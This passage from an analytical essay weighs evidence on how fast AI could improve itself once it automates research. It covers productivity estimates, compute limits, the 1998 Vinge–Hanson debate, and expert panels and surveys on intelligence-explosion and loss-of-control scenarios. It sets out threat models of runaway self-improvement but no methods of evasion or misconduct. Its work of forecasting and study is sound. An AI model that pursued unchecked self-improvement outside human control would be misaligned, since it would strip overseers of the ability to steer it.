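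They then make a rough estimate of the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. If AI did not help researchers at all then and now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff believed, their productivity has grown by about 9% per point, which is too little for a self-sustaining acceleration.

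Each improvement leads to a further one about 0.56 times as large (this ratio is the r in Yudkowsky's 1998 argument about better software). The improvements add up to about 2.3 times the first one, which is still enough to speed up progress.

Both the 15% and the 9% are fairly uncertain. The 15% depends on how fast algorithms have improved, and the estimates Cunningham and colleagues collect differ widely. The table uses their method and assumes in every row that research effort tripled each year.

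| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Research each doubling takes, compared with the one before | Gain in research productivity needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2.3 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 2 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.8 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 1.4 times | 7% |

The tenfold estimate, from 2026, covers every stage of training. If it is right, a gain of 9% a point would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But the estimate is hard to reconcile with Epoch's index, whose rise of 15 points a year fits a tenfold gain from algorithms and bigger computers combined. If training compute alone grew four- or fivefold, algorithms contributed only about a twofold gain.

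The 9% could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If researchers were only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4% a point. But 9% is an average over 16 points, and AI has probably become more useful with each one. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, each of those added about 19%, which is above the threshold.

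Another way to estimate the gain from a better AI is to ask how many extra copies of the existing one would be equally useful. Older research from Epoch suggests that a one-point improvement is worth about 15% to 30% more copies. If AI agents account for a tenth of a company's research spending, a one-point improvement raises research effort by only 1.5% to 3%. Even using the 30% figure, the company would have to spend half its research budget on AI agents for a one-point improvement to raise research effort by 15%.

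No company has published that share, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the fraction of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That fraction must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, but at that rate it could soon become large.

Two of the economists who wrote the paper also discuss it in a research note for METR (2026). They say the most uncertain link is the extent to which more capable models speed up algorithmic progress. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks they considered, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

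### The record beside the early forecasts

Progress so far looks more like Sandberg's "swell" than Clemmensen's "spike". It has come from thousands of researchers at several companies, and much of it depended on computers that take months or years to build. Over three years, people could watch AI advance from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of many hours, whereas Vinge said that a hard takeoff might come without obvious precursors.

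Other developments fit a hard takeoff better. METR's time horizons have doubled faster since 2024. AI has also begun to improve the software it runs on, which Yudkowsky expected to be the quickest form of feedback. If the gain per index point is rising, as Cunningham and colleagues think, the feedback may be getting close to self-sustaining.

Much of the evidence fits both forecasts. Exponential growth, for example, isn't necessarily explosive. Princeton CITP points out that a savings account paying 1% interest also grows exponentially. AI's small effect on daily life fits both forecasts too, because in a soft takeoff companies would need years to put AI to use, and in Clemmensen's scenario the world would have looked normal until a few days before the end.

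A more basic limitation of all these comparisons is that takeoff begins with AI at about the human level, and most of the measurements come from earlier years. They show fairly smooth progress toward that level. Someone who expects a hard takeoff could have predicted the same progress if they thought the sudden change would come only after AI could do nearly all of the research.

### When AI does most of the research

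If AI did part of the research instantly and people took as long as before to do the rest, research would go twice as fast when AI did half of it, ten times as fast when AI did 90%, and a hundred times as fast when AI did 99%. If AI's share grew by ten percentage points a year, the speed would double over the first five years and rise another fivefold over the next four. In the tenth year, people would no longer limit the speed. Extrapolating from the first five years would greatly underestimate the later acceleration.

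Computing power would still set a limit, because AI researchers and their experiments would have to share it. About 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. AI researchers might learn to choose better experiments or run smaller ones. Economists have tried to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

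Some better algorithms may also be useful only on bigger computers. Cunningham and colleagues give a simple formula for an extreme case, in which ability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. If compute stays at 10, raising algorithmic quality from 10 to 1,000 leaves ability at 100. AI researchers could then make a major discovery and have to wait years for enough compute to benefit from it.

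Progress could also fall below the smooth trend. The trend has depended on rapid growth in both staff and computers, and a workforce that triples every year would be 243 times as large after five years. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022. That can't continue for long unless revenue from AI covers the cost. Local opposition is another obstacle, and it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If money or electricity runs short before AI can do most of the research, progress might slow down just when many people expect it to take off.

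AI companies could reduce this uncertainty with an experiment that gives different teams random amounts of staff and computing power. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies start by asking their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computers, or twice as many of both.

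## What panels and surveys of experts expected

Asking informed people for their best guess is an old method in this debate. In *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, Hanson (1998) announced that he had invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's ideas in up to 1,500 words each, and that 13 had replied. Vinge answered them one by one, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians list in September.

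A response rate of 38% is respectable, but the 13 people who replied weren't a cross-section of the 34 Hanson invited. Three of them wrote science fiction, and several others were regulars on the mailing list. Those who didn't reply included Good, Moravec, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the economists Brad DeLong and Hal Varian, and Clemmensen, who had forecast a takeoff within hours.

### What the thirteen thought

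Bostrom began by separating three ideas that Vinge had combined under the word "singularity". Verticality is a point at which technology starts to advance extremely fast, superintelligence is the creation of minds greater than human, and unpredictability is the claim that we can know almost nothing about what happens afterwards. Bostrom found the first two plausible and doubted the third. He thought we could use economics to predict some of the behaviour of superintelligences that had to compete, and could predict a good deal more from a superintelligence's goals if people had chosen them.

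People remained confused about what "singularity" meant, and Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. Yudkowsky (2007) pointed out in an essay on the blog of MIRI, the institute he co-founded, that strong versions of the main ideas contradict each other. For example, someone who extends Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is predicting a period that is supposed to be unpredictable, and is also assuming that the smarter AI won't speed up progress.

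On speed, Yudkowsky took the most extreme position. He wrote that once an AI could improve itself, the whole process might take a fraction of a second, and that the AI could start far below the human level. He also argued that the result would be good and that nobody could avoid it. Vinge admitted to sharing the feeling, and for that reason distrusted it. Many of the most successful ideologies, he noted, have paired "this is good" with "this is inevitable", whether or not either was true. (Yudkowsky has since become one of the best-known people warning that superintelligence could be a disaster.)

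Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of people and companies that work at their usual pace. His example was office computers, which firms had used for decades before economists saw much effect on productivity. He thought large improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

Hanson distinguished a jump in output from a faster rate of growth. If the world economy grows by 4% a year and a new kind of mind suddenly makes it twice as productive, output doubles once and then goes back to growing by 4% a year. Growth stays faster only if the new minds keep finding improvements at a faster rate, and Hanson thought the easy ones would run out. He compared this to school, where teachers start with the most valuable concepts and each further year adds less. His distinction is sound,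 but we can't tell from it whether AI will cause a single jump or lasting faster growth.

Damien Sullivan addressed the other question, whether people could follow what a superintelligence thinks. He suggested that all undamaged humans and other thinking beings can comprehend the same things, and that they differ in the way a computer with 16 megabytes of memory differs from one with 4 kilobytes. Corbin made the same claim on the list four years later. Sullivan called it a "very vague thesis" and added that he might never find out if he was wrong. He allowed that beings who thought a thousand times faster than us could "swamp us all", though he didn't think this especially likely.

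The physicist Michael Nielsen thought that even a much smarter AI would be partly predictable. He argued that to predict something, we only need reasons to think some outcomes are more likely than others. Bill Clinton, for example, was very likely but not certain to win the 1996 American election. We also know some things that no AI could do, such as send a signal faster than light or copy an unknown quantum state, but these limits leave open nearly everything people would want to know about a takeoff. Nielsen also doubted that superintelligent machines would want to run human affairs, remarking that Richard Feynman never ran for president.

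We can't count these essays as votes on takeoff speed, because while Yudkowsky, More and Hanson addressed speed directly, others wrote about how technology spreads or what the future might feel like to live in. Vinge wrote that most people he talked to doubted that anyone could build a human-level AI at all. These commentators had already accepted that someone could, and mostly objected to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

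### Vinge's ranking and Hanson's disappointment

In his ranking of 16 September, Vinge put a very hard takeoff from networked devices first and a failure to manage complexity second. Two slower routes tied for third: using computers to strengthen human thinking, and gradually merging people and machines.

Vinge favoured a hard takeoff from networked devices but gave no probabilities. The favourite among five possible outcomes needs only slightly more than a 20% chance, so he may have thought that it probably wouldn't happen. His first four outcomes don't explicitly include a lone AI built in a laboratory, the case that Good and Yudkowsky had in mind, although he wrote in the same message that AI had a "high possibility" of a hard takeoff.

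Vinge offered a test for his second outcome. He would bet that programmers would fail to manage the complexity of large systems if they kept designing them by conventional engineering, but he would bet on the singularity if they turned to less predictable methods, more like biology. He thought that people might describe the most powerful systems in animal terms within ten or fifteen years. Developers now train language models instead of writing their abilities line by line, which is close to what he described. So complexity has probably been less of an obstacle than he feared, though this is evidence only about whether human-level AI will arrive, not about what happens afterwards.

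Hanson wanted to argue about speed. On 7 September, he wrote that most thoughtful people would accept enormous changes over a billion years, while Vinge expected them within a few years of superhuman AI. Vinge argued that machines can run simulations faster than brains. Hanson replied that economic growth had sped up greatly over the previous hundred thousand years without any change in the speed of neurons. He added that computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without much effect on growth.

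Finney suggested that there were still too few computers to make a difference, but that if trends continued, their total power would overtake that of all human brains within a few decades. Hanson answered that even if computing power was what mattered, this might mean an economy that doubled every two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough to be what Vinge had in mind. Finney's argument was reasonable, but it meant that nobody could test the claim until computers had caught up with human brains.

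Hanson hoped Vinge would defend his view in detail, but would settle for a consensus that Vinge hadn't supported it. Yudkowsky objected that Vinge was busy, and that a coherent analysis from somebody else should count too. About half an hour after forwarding Vinge's ranking, Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle." He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge meant only that big changes would come with superhuman minds, and that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast but wasn't willing to elaborate on them. Two days later Hanson turned to Yudkowsky's example of computers that design faster computers, which included numbers.

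Yudkowsky summed up the discussion in mock-biblical verse. In his summary, the mathematician saw a problem of self-reference, the economist saw another economic revolution, and Yudkowsky, who designed minds, saw intelligence overturning the rules. Each trusted his own field above all the others. If he was right, a panel's conclusions depend heavily on which professions the organiser invites.

### The sceptical panel of 2009

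In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel to study the long-term effects of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, most of them AI researchers, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Tom Dietterich. They worked by email and phone for several months and met at Asilomar in California in February 2009.

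One of the AAAI panel's three subgroups considered the intelligence explosion. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup wanted researchers to explain to the public that such outcomes were unlikely. Some members also wanted more work on defining "intelligence explosion", so it is hard to know exactly what the others doubted.

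The chairs reported no vote or probabilities and didn't explain why the group was confident. "Unlikely" could mean one chance in five or one in a million. It could also mean that human-level AI was too far off to worry about, which is a separate question from how fast a takeoff would be. The chairs did mention that AI researchers were openly somewhat disappointed with their field's progress.

In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, from a few years later, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had thought the warnings from outside AI too alarmist. Five years on, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, which he attributed mainly to machine perception finally starting to work. Better image recognition is a good reason to expect human-level AI sooner, but it is hardly evidence about how quickly such an AI would improve itself. The researchers' scepticism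 in 2009 may therefore have rested more on their field's slow progress than on any flaw they had found in Good's argument.

### Asking everyone the same question

Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking many people the same questions and having them answer with numbers. In 2012 and 2013, the philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents had to assume that it would exist at some point, then estimate the probability that AI would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within thirty.

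| Group | Replies | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
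| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

The typical respondent thus expected superintelligence to arrive decades after human-level AI. Their 10% estimate for a transition within two years is an upper limit on the probability they gave to a hard takeoff in Vinge's sense, which would take only 100 hours.

The overall figure of 75% depends on who answered. People who go to conferences on general AI, who presumably take the idea seriously, were the most confident group and the most likely to reply. They received 20% of the invitations but sent 42% of the answers. Among the most-cited researchers the median was only 50%, but 71 of the 100 didn't reply, so we don't know what that group as a whole believed.

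AI Impacts has surveyed a broader group, researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted in 2016 replied, or about 21%. Its definition of high-level machine intelligence was stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, because unaided machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of reaching that level, and a 50% chance within thirty.

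These figures resemble those from the most-cited researchers, but the two surveys measure from different starting points. The second starts from a machine that already beats human workers at every task, which is much of the progress Müller and Bostrom were asking about. If respondents had noticed this, they should have given higher probabilities in the second survey.

AI Impacts also put the intelligence explosion to them as an argument. If AI did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Respondents said how likely this argument was to be broadly correct:

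- 12% called it quite likely (a chance above 80%).
- 17% called it likely.
- 21% thought the chances about even.
- 24% called it unlikely.
- 26% called it quite unlikely (20% or less).

Half of the respondents gave the argument for an intelligence explosion at least a roughly even chance of being correct. But when another question asked whether progress would become about ten times faster within two years of high-level machine intelligence, the median answer was 20%. The second question has a shorter deadline, and people may also find it easier to agree that something "could" happen than to predict that it will. Whether experts seem to accept or reject the intelligence explosion therefore depends on which question is cited.

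### Arrival dates and takeoff speeds

The best-known results of these surveys are dates, which are even more sensitive to wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a later survey by Grace and colleagues, reports 2,778 replies, a response rate of about 15%. The combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. For automating every occupation, the date was 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, although they should be close together because an occupation is made up of tasks.

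The date when human-level AI arrives is separate from the speed of takeoff, though people often treat an early date as a forecast of a fast takeoff. Someone could expect human-level AI in 2030 and superintelligence in 2060, or the first in 2080 and the second a week later. The AI Impacts surveys suggest that researchers distinguish between the two. Between 2016 and 2023, their forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2061 to 2047, but their opinion on the intelligence-explosion argument hardly changed.

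The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is also about when artificial general intelligence will arrive. Under its demanding definition, AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In April and May 2026, the median expert on its panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If it did arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. The expert figures together imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, which is half of the 80%.

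The institute has warned that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, which is a reason to expect the date to move earlier again. No comparable results exist yet for the speed of a takeoff, so we can't tell whether the same experts would underestimate that too.

A September 2026 paper bears more directly on takeoff. Its more than 20 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. According to the magazine Exame, they write that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. If that happened, AI could do much of the work on its own successors, but how fast those successors improved would still depend on the returns to research and the supply of computers.

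Pachocki and Clark can see unreleased models and internal measurements that most survey respondents can't, which makes their opinion more informative. They also work for companies that benefit when people expect rapid progress. People who already agreed with the paper were the most likely to join it, so we can't compare it with the 2009 panel to measure how much opinion across the whole field has changed.
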